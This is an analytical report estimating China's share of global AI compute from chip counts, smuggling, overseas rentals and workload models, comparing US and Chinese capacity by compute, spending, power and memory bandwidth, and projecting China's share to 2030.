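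"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times that size. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a contract between sites. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

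The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned projects. The licence requirement could reduce smuggling as well as renting. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details, including the threshold.

Rentals may have risen shortly before BIS issued the rule. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, and International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure capacity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much computing the rule affects. If the agency enforces the rule strictly, China's compute use could drop sharply in 2027 even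 if the amount it owns stays the same.

### China's share with each source included

The table below starts with ChinaTalk's count of legal and Chinese-made chips and adds the other sources one at a time. The world total is Epoch AI's 20 million H100e for the end of 2025. The fourth column uses 22 million to allow for chips Epoch's total leaves out.

| Chips included | China's total (H100e) | Share of 20 million | Share of 22 million | Approximate 90% range (of 20 million) |
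|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.37 million | 6.8% | 6.2% | 5–8% |
| Plus smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.82 million | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7–14% |
| Plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 2.03 million | 10.1% | 9.2% | 8–15% |
| Plus smuggled (ChinaTalk) and rented chips | 2.84 million | 14.2% | 12.9% | 11–20% |
| Plus smuggled (Epoch AI) and rented chips | 3.05 million | 15.3% | 13.9% | 12–21% |

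Chinese companies therefore own about 10% of world AI compute, counting smuggled chips. Epoch's customs-based measure of where chips are located also gives about 10%. The official Chinese total for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million H100e, falls between the first two rows, which is consistent with only some owners of smuggled chips reporting them.

Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips with King's lower figure would put the share at 12% or 13%, while using King's upper figure would put it above 50%.

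The ranges depend on how the errors combine. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for its full total, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute. Those limits match the sum of every source's low end and the sum of every source's high end, but the estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. The table's ranges are based on the assumption that the errors are unrelated and partly cancel. Combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million for ChinaTalk's full total.

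Chips missing from the world total affect China's share less. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips are already in the total of 20 million, so adding them to China's count doesn't increase it. The total does omit chips from smaller Chinese makers. King also describes it as covering only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which would leave out Huawei. Adding all the Chinese-made chips would raise the world total to no more than 20.9 million and lower the largest share in the table from 15.3% to 14.6%. The 22 million figure allows for missing chips from all countries.

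Some chips could also be counted in two rows. PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that Megaspeed faces scrutiny over alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips outside China. If the missing 50,000 chips are still abroad and used by Chinese customers, they belong with the rented chips. Counting them as both smuggled and rented would overstate China's share by about half a percentage point.

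The Megaspeed case could also raise the estimates. The United States had blacklisted the company and its affiliates by late November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). A headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China linked to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. At the price per H100e that Epoch uses for Megaspeed's missing chips, $7 billion would buy about 460,000 H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The sum may include legal sales, rented chips or sales from 2026, so analysts can't simply add it to the table.

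## Estimating compute from the work China's AI services do

Analysts can also estimate China's compute from the work its AI services do instead of counting chips. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk did this in April 2026 and got about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same total as the newsletter's chip count. The workloads account for only about a tenth of that, and the rest comes from assumptions about how much of the time Chinese chips sit idle.

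### From workloads to 558,000 H100e

Corvino starts with inference, which he estimates would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest category, at 50,000 H100e, is companies that connect their own software to AI models. Chinese companies disclose little about this, so Corvino begins with American data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Counting each at its minimum gives about 290 trillion tokens. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour:

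290 trillion ÷ (0.8 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ 41,000 H100e

He then adds rough guesses for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and sets Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. He thinks the true Chinese figure could be between 20,000 and 70,000 H100e.

Estimates for other categories have even less evidence behind them. Corvino allots 30,000 H100e to the systems that recommend videos and products, and 45,000 to a group that includes government surveillance, military uses and industry. He is least confident in the 45,000 figure. He estimates that 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

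Training needs a separate calculation because developers do it in bursts. Corvino starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds 50%, because he assumes Chinese labs understate their compute. He scales this up to cover five large companies, ten mid-sized labs, five state and military bodies, and work on video, images and self-driving cars. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to about 70 V3 training runs at the adjusted figure. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours a year, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.

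| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, running continuously | sum of the workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| China's whole stock | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% allows for quiet nights, capacity held back for sudden demand and time that chips spend waiting for data.

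### The 20% assumption

Corvino calls the last divisor whole-fleet utilisation. He defines it as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. It is lower than 55% because it includes chips in transit, new clusters that are still starting up and reserves. He took the figure from conversations and from other analysts' estimates, and considers 10% to 30% plausible:

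558,000 ÷ 10% ≈ 5.6 million H100e

558,000 ÷ 30% ≈ 1.9 million H100e

China's share of a world stock of 20 million H100e could therefore be 28%, 14% or 9%, depending on this one number. The 55% matters much less. Across Corvino's range of 40% to 70%, the final total only varies between 2.3 and 3.6 million.

The last step also seems to correct for idle time twice. Corvino divides 558,000 H100e by 20%, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. By his definition, the 20% should apply to working chips, which are the 237,000 H100e running inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over a year. Dividing that 271,000 by 20% gives 1.36 million H100e, half his result. His total implies that just under 10% of China's chips are working at any moment, slightly below the bottom of his own range.

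The calculation works if 20% is the share of chips that owners have put into service. But then the other four-fifths of China's AI chips would be in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve, and delivery delays can't explain that many. At the rate China bought and made chips in 2025, even the four-month delay that Epoch AI assumed at Horinger would delay less than a fifth of the country's year-end stock.

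### Agreement with the chip count

Corvino and his colleague Aqib Zakaria, who counted the chips, compared results only after both had finished. ChinaTalk suggests that because their estimates matched, they may be roughly right, although Corvino accepts that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The match is weak evidence because Corvino's method would have agreed with almost any plausible count. Corvino's workloads fit the low end of Zakaria's range, 1.8 million H100e, at 31% utilisation, and the high end, 4.8 million, at 12%. At 28%, they fit the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Without the double correction, the estimate is 1.36 million, which happens to match ChinaTalk's count of legal and Chinese-made chips alone. The 20% utilisation figure may also depend on chip counts. If other analysts arrived at it by comparing known workloads with an estimated stock of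 chips, the argument is partly circular.

The minimum of 558,000 H100e doesn't depend on the 20% figure, but it rules out very little because sales records already show that China has about twice that many.

### What Chinese developers reported in 2026

China's AI developers said they were short of compute, which would be surprising if four-fifths of the country's AI chips were idle. In January, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that daily demand already took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin thought American labs had 10 to 100 times as much.

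DeepSeek limited access to its V4-Pro model when it released a preview in April, and charged up to 12 times as much for it as for V4-Flash. The company blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Eduardo Baptista reported. It expected limited throughput until the second half of the year, when Huawei was due to ship large systems using its Ascend 950PR chips, according to the South China Morning Post. Another developer, Moonshot AI, combined capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3 and then looked for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model, Semafor reports, citing The Information.

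A group of American and British writers and researchers heard similar complaints when they toured Chinese labs in late April and early May. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert describes "desperation for more Nvidia chips" for training, though staff spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so that estimate would put China's compute slightly below Corvino's range. Both accounts come from the same trip, so they aren't independent evidence.

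According to another traveller's account, by Interconnected (2026), some labs used 60% of their chips for research, 20% for pre-training and 20% for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. Corvino allows only about a sixth of his training hours for research outside production runs. If research took 60% at every lab, his training pool would grow from 128,000 to 265,000 H100e and his final total to 3.5 million. That is probably too high, because his production runs already include some failed experiments and small tests.

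By July the shortage seemed less severe. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of what Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard around a large AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin calls scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs still wanted better chips, but most labs training leading models used Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware through partners abroad. Triolo expected more Chinese-made clusters by the end of the year.

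Interviews like these are good evidence of which chips developers want and what they use them for, but poor evidence of how many they have, since a lab with 100,000 chips can feel as short of them as a lab with 10,000. The companies also have reasons to stress the shortage. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions could make AI less safe, which is an argument for loosening them, and DeepSeek's explanation helped justify a high price. Hosts also choose what to show visitors. A reader who works at one of the labs replied to Lambert that staff had probably hidden their rivalries from the guests.

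DeepSeek's limits on V4-Pro are stronger evidence than its explanation, because turning customers away costs money. But all these reports come from companies that build leading models, and the tour didn't include the local governments and state-owned firms whose computing centres are most likely to be idle.

### Shortage and idle chips together

Chips can sit idle in weak local centres while advanced ones are scarce, because the idle chips don't relieve the shortage. CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that use of AI computing facilities varied widely and that centres led by local governments or state firms needed to deliver more. Busy companies also have idle hours. In August 2026 DeepSeek (2026) introduced off-peak prices at half the peak rate, which suggests it had spare capacity outside busy hours. This is consistent with Corvino's 55% figure for inference chips.

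The shortage is harder to reconcile with average use of 20% across the whole fleet. If busy owners use their chips 55% of the time, a 20% average means they hold at most 36% of the fleet (20 ÷ 55), even if every other chip is switched off. But by Dean's figures, four large technology companies had nearly two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese users at the end of 2024, and two of them, Alibaba and Tencent, have complained of shortages. If those four ran their chips at 55% and everyone else ran theirs at 5%, the average would be about 37%.

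Chips rented abroad raise a similar problem. ChinaTalk's chip count includes about 1 million H100e of them, which alone could do twice the work on Corvino's list at 55% utilisation. Few companies pay for foreign chips and leave them unused, so either China rents much less than ChinaTalk counts, or the list leaves out a lot of work.

China's official national "utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities in June need not contradict the 20%, because it appears to measure the share of racks that contain equipment, not how much the chips are used. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls the figure a "utilization rate", but a Chinese account of the same press conference, IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), uses 上架率, the term for the share of racks that are filled.

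### Newer figures for token use

Official token counts suggest that Corvino's list is too short, though they are hard to convert into numbers of chips. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that at Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, the 140 trillion tokens a day reported for March 2026 would need 7.3 million H100e, even if they were never idle.

Corvino's own estimate for casual users implies a rate about 16 times as fast. If 300 million people each use 1,000 tokens a day and need only 1,000 H100e in total, each H100e processes 12.5 million tokens an hour. The table applies both rates to the official figures.

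| Period | Tokens per day | H100e running at 0.8 million tokens an hour | H100e running at 12.5 million tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 58 trillion | 3.0 million | 193,000 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 5.2 million | 333,000 |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 7.3 million | 467,000 |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | 26 million | 1.7 million |

The June figure comes from TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At the slower rate, processing that many tokens would take more chips than Epoch AI counted worldwide in March, so that rate can't be right for these tokens. Many of them are probably text that models read rather than write. A chip can read many tokens at once but has to write an answer one token after another, so reading takes much less chip time per token. AI agents read the same material repeatedly, so their growing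 use raises the token count far more than the chip time needed.

Even at the faster rate, generating the March tokens would take twice as many chips as Corvino assigns to all inference. The June tokens would take 1.7 million H100e running nonstop, or 3 million at 55% utilisation, which is more than his estimate of China's entire stock.

The token counts are also hard to reconcile. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) cites a government survey in which daily use rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens during 2025. Linear growth between those figures would average about 50 trillion a day, and exponential growth about 21 trillion. The survey's annual total works out to 58 trillion a day, so either most of the rise came early in the year or the total and the daily figures cover different things.

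ByteDance's assistant Doubao processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). That would be about 86% of the national total, which suggests either that one company dominates Chinese AI use or that ByteDance and the government count tokens differently. The jump to 500 trillion is also suspiciously large, since reported use grew 40% in the first quarter of 2026 and then more than 3.5-fold in the second. Agents could have caused much of that increase, but so could a broader count.

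Corvino estimated that if inference grew fivefold during 2026, China would need about 11 million H100e by December. According to official figures, token use had already grown fivefold by June, when China's reported AI computing capacity was equivalent to only about 2.2 million H100e. Chip numbers can't have grown as fast as token use. If the token count is consistent, more efficient models, tokens that take less compute and previously idle chips must have made up the difference. Even if the need for inference chips grew only 2.5-fold, about 1.2 million H100e would have been running inference by June. That is 43% of Corvino's estimated fleet, more than twice the share he assumed, and would help explain why developers were short of compute.

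## How Chinese and US capacity compare under different measures

On most measures, the United States has five to ten times as much AI capacity as China, but China generates more than twice as much electricity. The table divides each American figure by the Chinese one, so a number above 1 means the United States leads.

| Measure | Date | US figure ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | end of 2025 | about 7 |
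| Compute located in the country | added since 2022 | about 7 |
| Compute used | published December 2026 | about 8 |
| Compute of the five largest developers | published December 2026 | about 10 |
| Electrical power of AI chips | start of 2026 | about 6 |
| Capital spending by large cloud companies | 2025 | about 5.5 |
| Electricity generated, for all purposes | 2025 | about 0.4 |

### Compute owned, located and used

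The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million H100e. Chinese companies owned about 2 million, counting Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, which makes the ratio 7 to 1. Without the smuggled chips, the ratio is 10 to 1. Both ratios slightly understate the American lead because they omit smaller American owners such as SpaceXAI.

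Epoch's measure of where chips are located also gives 7 to 1. Other writers use similar numbers, including Dan Wang in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (roughly seven times) and Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (70% of world compute for the United States and 10% for China). But location doesn't show who benefits from the chips. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), and a count by location includes those chips in the US total.

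*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute use at roughly 8 to 1. At that ratio, China's share of world use can be at most 11%, and that assumes no other country uses any AI chips. If other countries used 15%, China's share would be just over 9%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 14%, which includes about a million rented H100e, is above that limit, so the two sources can't be describing the same stock of chips. Either Chinese companies rent less than ChinaTalk estimates, or American use grew faster than Chinese use during 2026.

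### Compute available to one developer

The Institute for Progress finds a wider gap, roughly 10 to 1, between the five largest developers in each country. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five American developers used in December 2025. The last column compares each developer's use with the 2 million H100e that all Chinese companies together owned.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% range | Relative to all Chinese-owned compute |
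|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 86% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 78% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 59% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 49% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 30% |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the five largest Chinese developers would have had about 610,000 in total, or an average of about 120,000 each. This estimate is rough because the two sources may refer to different dates.

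*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If that American lab is OpenAI, the Chinese one has about 500,000 H100e. If the Institute for Progress is also right, the other four Chinese developers share only about 110,000. Both estimates can be right only if China's compute is very concentrated in one company. That company would most likely be ByteDance, given how much it plans to spend and how many tokens it processes, but the estimates may be inconsistent.

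The gap is far wider for small Chinese developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of another would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of the compute ratio, and by the same rule ten times the compute would give about 3.2 times the speed. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

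Ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute a single lab has. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, two and a half times as much as all Chinese companies combined. But DeepMind probably used less than half of that, because Google rents much of its compute to customers and also uses it to run services such as recommendations, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

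### Spending

Aberdeen Investments reports that American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, about 13 times the roughly $67 billion spent by Chinese ones. Aberdeen warns that the Chinese figure may be too low because state telecom companies and many smaller firms also build data centres. The warning is justified, because in 2024 alone three private companies, two state telecom companies and local governments spent or planned to spend about 240 billion yuan ($34 billion), about half of Aberdeen's total for the whole period.

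The Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would invest $70 billion in 2025. For the American side, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Epoch AI puts the growth of such spending at about 70% a year, which implies roughly $380 billion in 2025:

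$380 billion ÷ $70 billion ≈ 5.4

The true ratio for cloud companies may be higher, since a chip shortage kept Tencent from spending as much as it planned. Adding the state telecom companies would lower the ratio.

A dollar also buys less compute in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Adjusting the spending ratio for this gives a US-to-China ratio of almost 9 to 1 in compute bought, close to the estimates of compute used. The agreement is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers.

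Projected spending doesn't suggest that China will overtake the US soon. China's planning agency expects computing networks to receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) between 2026 and 2030, which is less than the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### Why 5% of the compute uses 11.5% of the power

The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031. It gives China 11.5% of that power but only about 5% of the world's H100e, the share for legally bought and Chinese-made chips. Dividing compute by power shows how much less China gets from each gigawatt:

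China: 1 million H100e ÷ 3.5 GW ≈ 290,000 H100e per GW

Everyone else: 19 million H100e ÷ 26.5 GW ≈ 720,000 H100e per GW

The rest of the world gets about 2.5 times as much rated compute as China from the same amount of power. Similarly, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much per watt as Huawei's Horinger campus.

China's reliance on the H20 explains part of this. Nvidia rates the chip at 400 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so an H20 draws 57% as much power but does only 15% as much arithmetic. Huawei's chips are inefficient because their manufacturers use a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the ones TSMC uses for Nvidia's current chips, and larger transistors generally need more energy per operation. Chinese companies also couldn't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do more work per watt than the Hopper generation.

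A new figure for smuggling is hard to interpret because chips differ so much in efficiency. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI's mix of chips at the end of 2025 provided about 920,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100e, twice Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. Older chips would provide less compute from the same power. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026, so it can't directly replace Epoch's.

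### Memory bandwidth and running models

China's position looks better when capacity is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed. An Nvidia B200 has the rated arithmetic speed of about 3.2 Huawei 910Cs or nearly 17 Nvidia H20s. But the B200's memory runs at 8 terabytes per second, which is only 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's and twice as fast as the H20's, which Nvidia rates at 4 terabytes per second.

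A rough calculation shows what this does to the national comparison. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,000 H20s and 650,000 910Cs in China:

(1,495,000 × 4) + (650,000 × 3.2) ≈ 8.1 million terabytes per second

A B200 has about 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per H100e. If that ratio were typical, the world's 20 million H100e would have about 64 million terabytes per second of bandwidth. China's H20s and 910Cs would supply roughly an eighth of that, although they supply under 4% of the world's rated arithmetic capacity.

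An eighth probably overstates how many users China can serve. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating text, but arithmetic speed matters more when it processes a long document or a large body of code, as AI agents often do. Jason Li's index for AI agents, which also accounts for the links between chips, gives Nvidia's newest systems a much larger advantage than their memory speed alone would. An H20 works well for a chatbot that writes short replies with a mid-sized model, but much less well for a team of coding agents.

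### Jensen Huang's case for more chips and more power

Huang set out his case for combining many weak chips in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*.

Huang argued that "when you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips." American companies are short of power, so Nvidia has to get as much work as possible from each watt. A country with power to spare can run older, less efficient chips. Huang said China already has fully powered data centres standing empty, plenty of capacity to make 7-nanometre chips, and a networking company, Huawei, that can link large numbers of them with optical connections. He compared 7-nanometre chips with Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most of the models then in use. Better algorithms would further reduce the compute needed, and China has a large share of the world's AI researchers.

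Huawei's 910C is a 7-nanometre chip, like Nvidia's A100, but it gets most of the way to the rated speed of the newer H100 by combining two dies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 910Cs, about half of what Huawei made in 2025 by Epoch's figures. At Horinger's power use per chip, the 910Cs would draw about 450 megawatts, roughly twice as much as the Nvidia cluster. One Chinese developer could have such a cluster if it got half a year's supply of the chips, through either government allocation or the market.

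Huang's claims about quantity are less well supported. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has. IDC counted 812,000 in 2025. Epoch's count of Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 comes to about 710,000 H100e, while Anthropic was using 1.19 million by the end of 2025. Huang also said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. None of the estimates above comes close to that ratio, and it seems inconsistent with his claim that China has plenty.

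Patel and Huang disagreed most about whether any amount of compute is enough. Huang said China had already passed the threshold for building the dangerous models that worried Patel. Patel replied that no threshold exists, because any additional compute lets a developer train a better model, train it sooner or run more copies, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Even a lead of a few months can be useful, as when Anthropic held back its Mythos model while American companies used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

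Both views can be partly right. China may be able to get enough chips to train one strong model, even if a chip shortage delays that model and limits how widely it can be used. In that case, export controls would not deny China the capability, but they would delay it and reduce its scale.

### Memory, networking and software

ChinaTalk's reply to Huang also points out that Chinese companies have not yet mastered HBM3, the generation of memory that Nvidia used in the H100, and that Huawei's 910C relies on older, foreign-made HBM2E. When Patel raised this objection, Huang replied that Huawei can link more chips. ChinaTalk objects that no network can deliver data as fast as a chip's own memory.

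That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Huang, because memory speeds add up when engineers split a model among many chips and each chip reads its own part from its own memory. Seven 910Cs can together read about as fast as one of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin chips. But the seven chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and the Rubin chip avoids much of that exchange. Huawei's CloudMatrix reduces the delay from these exchanges but needs more equipment and power.

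ChinaTalk also warns that slow links could stop a model from learning properly, because corrections from different chips would arrive out of step. This risk applies when engineers let the chips run ahead without waiting for one another. In the usual method the chips wait, so slow links waste time and electricity but don't affect the result.

Huang weakened his own case most when he discussed software. Pressed on why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips if Huawei's will do, he said Nvidia's are better because they are easier to program, and that moving models to another maker's hardware takes a great deal of work. If so, a Huawei chip is a poorer substitute than its rated speed suggests. RAND also considers Chinese software and networking inferior to Nvidia's. Patel pointed out that American labs already run their models on several kinds of chip, which suggests that a determined developer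 can overcome the difficulty with enough work.

### The electricity argument

The best reason to think electricity will matter more than chips is that the US shortage of grid connections may outlast China's current shortage of chips. Chip factories can expand, but grid connections depend on power lines, permits and equipment that take years to put in place.

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total. Running all 3.5 gigawatts of China's AI capacity continuously would use about 0.3% of the country's electricity. If the United States has 70% of the world's AI capacity, running it continuously would use about 4% of American electricity.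 Each further doubling of AI capacity is therefore much harder for the American grid to absorb than for China's.

The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that a data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Many American companies avoid this wait by burning gas on site, but large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. OpenAI has warned the American government that an "electron gap" threatens the country's lead, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly for this reason. OpenAI and Musk's company both want faster approval for their own power supplies, so they have an interest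 in making these warnings.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. It would lose roughly $550 million if it opened a year late and about $440 million if the price of electricity doubled. Their model doesn't include China, but the result suggests that China's advantage lies more in how quickly it can supply power than in how cheaply.

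That advantage is worth little without chips to plug in. By Epoch's location measure, the United States had about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, some 12.4 million more than China. Closing that gap with Huawei's 910C would take:

12.4 million ÷ 0.77 ≈ 16 million chips

Those chips would draw about 24 gigawatts. China plans to add 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, and three months of additions could supply that much even if the new plants averaged only a third of their rated output. But Huawei would need about 27 years to make the chips at its 2025 production rate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.

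Power shortages could still shrink the American lead by leaving chips in storage. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were operating, though it attributes the difference to ordinary installation time. If a lack of power idled half the American chips and no Chinese ones, the American lead would fall from 7:1 to 3.5:1. For electricity to determine which country has more computing capacity, American shortages would have to get much worse while China's supply of chips grew many times over. That could happen, but it hadn't by the end of 2026.

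### Frontier training, serving users and national resilience

For training the most advanced models, the useful measure is how much compute one developer can put into well-connected clusters of good chips. National totals are a poor guide, and American lawmakers seem to have recognized this. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. By the estimates above, China already had about 14%. ChinaTalk reports that his later bill, the SCALE Act, dropped the national cap and would instead limit exported chips to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make in quantity.

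Serving users depends more on total compute, because thousands of separate sites can each handle their own customers' requests. Parrack argues that a 9-to-1 US lead in total compute could become a 17-to-1 lead in compute for running models. If China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run models and China has 0.5. This assumes that the United States as a whole uses the same amount of compute for research as China. If five competing American labs each used half a unit, the United States would have 6.5 units left, a 13-to-1 lead.

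A country's own compute doesn't limit how many people use its models, however. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and data centres with US chips run them for customers around the world (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Compute counts for either country are therefore the wrong measure of Chinese models' influence abroad. They matter more for what Chinese companies can serve at home and earn money from.

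Resilience is the ability to keep AI services running when other countries withdraw their help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that foreign providers can cut off access in a crisis, or during a dispute over prices or sanctions, so chips rented abroad should count for little. Chips inside the country and the power to run them count for more. China is well supplied with power but would find it harder to replace the chips. Chinese designers supplied about 900,000 of the 2 million H100e that Chinese companies own, and more than half of that 900,000 is in Huawei 910Cs whose memory came from abroad.

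## Forecasts of China's share to 2030

China will keep about 10% of the world's AI compute only if it gets about 10% of each year's new compute. In 2026 it was on course to get less, because Huawei was short of memory and Beijing kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for sale. Forecasts for later years vary widely with their assumptions about how much memory Chinese factories will make and how many chips China will import, and with the kinds of computing they include.

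### How fast China's stock must grow

If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, China's stock has to double every year too to keep its share. The table starts at the end of 2025, when Chinese companies owned about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e, counting smuggled chips. Its figures are in millions of H100e and don't account for retired chips.

| End of year | World stock, doubling | China's 10% | China must add | World stock, tripling | China's 10% | China must add |
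|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 2 | – | 20 | 2 | – |
| 2026 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| 2027 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 180 | 18 | 12 |
| 2028 | 160 | 16 | 8 | 540 | 54 | 36 |
| 2029 | 320 | 32 | 16 | 1,620 | 162 | 108 |
| 2030 | 640 | 64 | 32 | 4,860 | 486 | 324 |

China gained about 1.1 million H100e in 2025, counting legal purchases, its own production and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. To hold its share through 2026, it would need to add nearly twice that much if the world's stock doubled, and almost four times as much if that stock tripled. In *AI 2027*, China's share stays nearly constant, which assumes that its stock grows about as fast as the world's.

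The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 but is unlikely to keep tripling every year until 2030. Tripling would require 360 million H100e of new chips in 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the largest supplier, to make nearly 100 million that year. Doubling every year would require 80 million in 2028, which is much closer to what chipmakers are likely to produce.

If China falls behind, its share drops quickly at first and then more slowly:

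new share = (old share + (growth factor − 1) × China's share of new compute) ÷ growth factor

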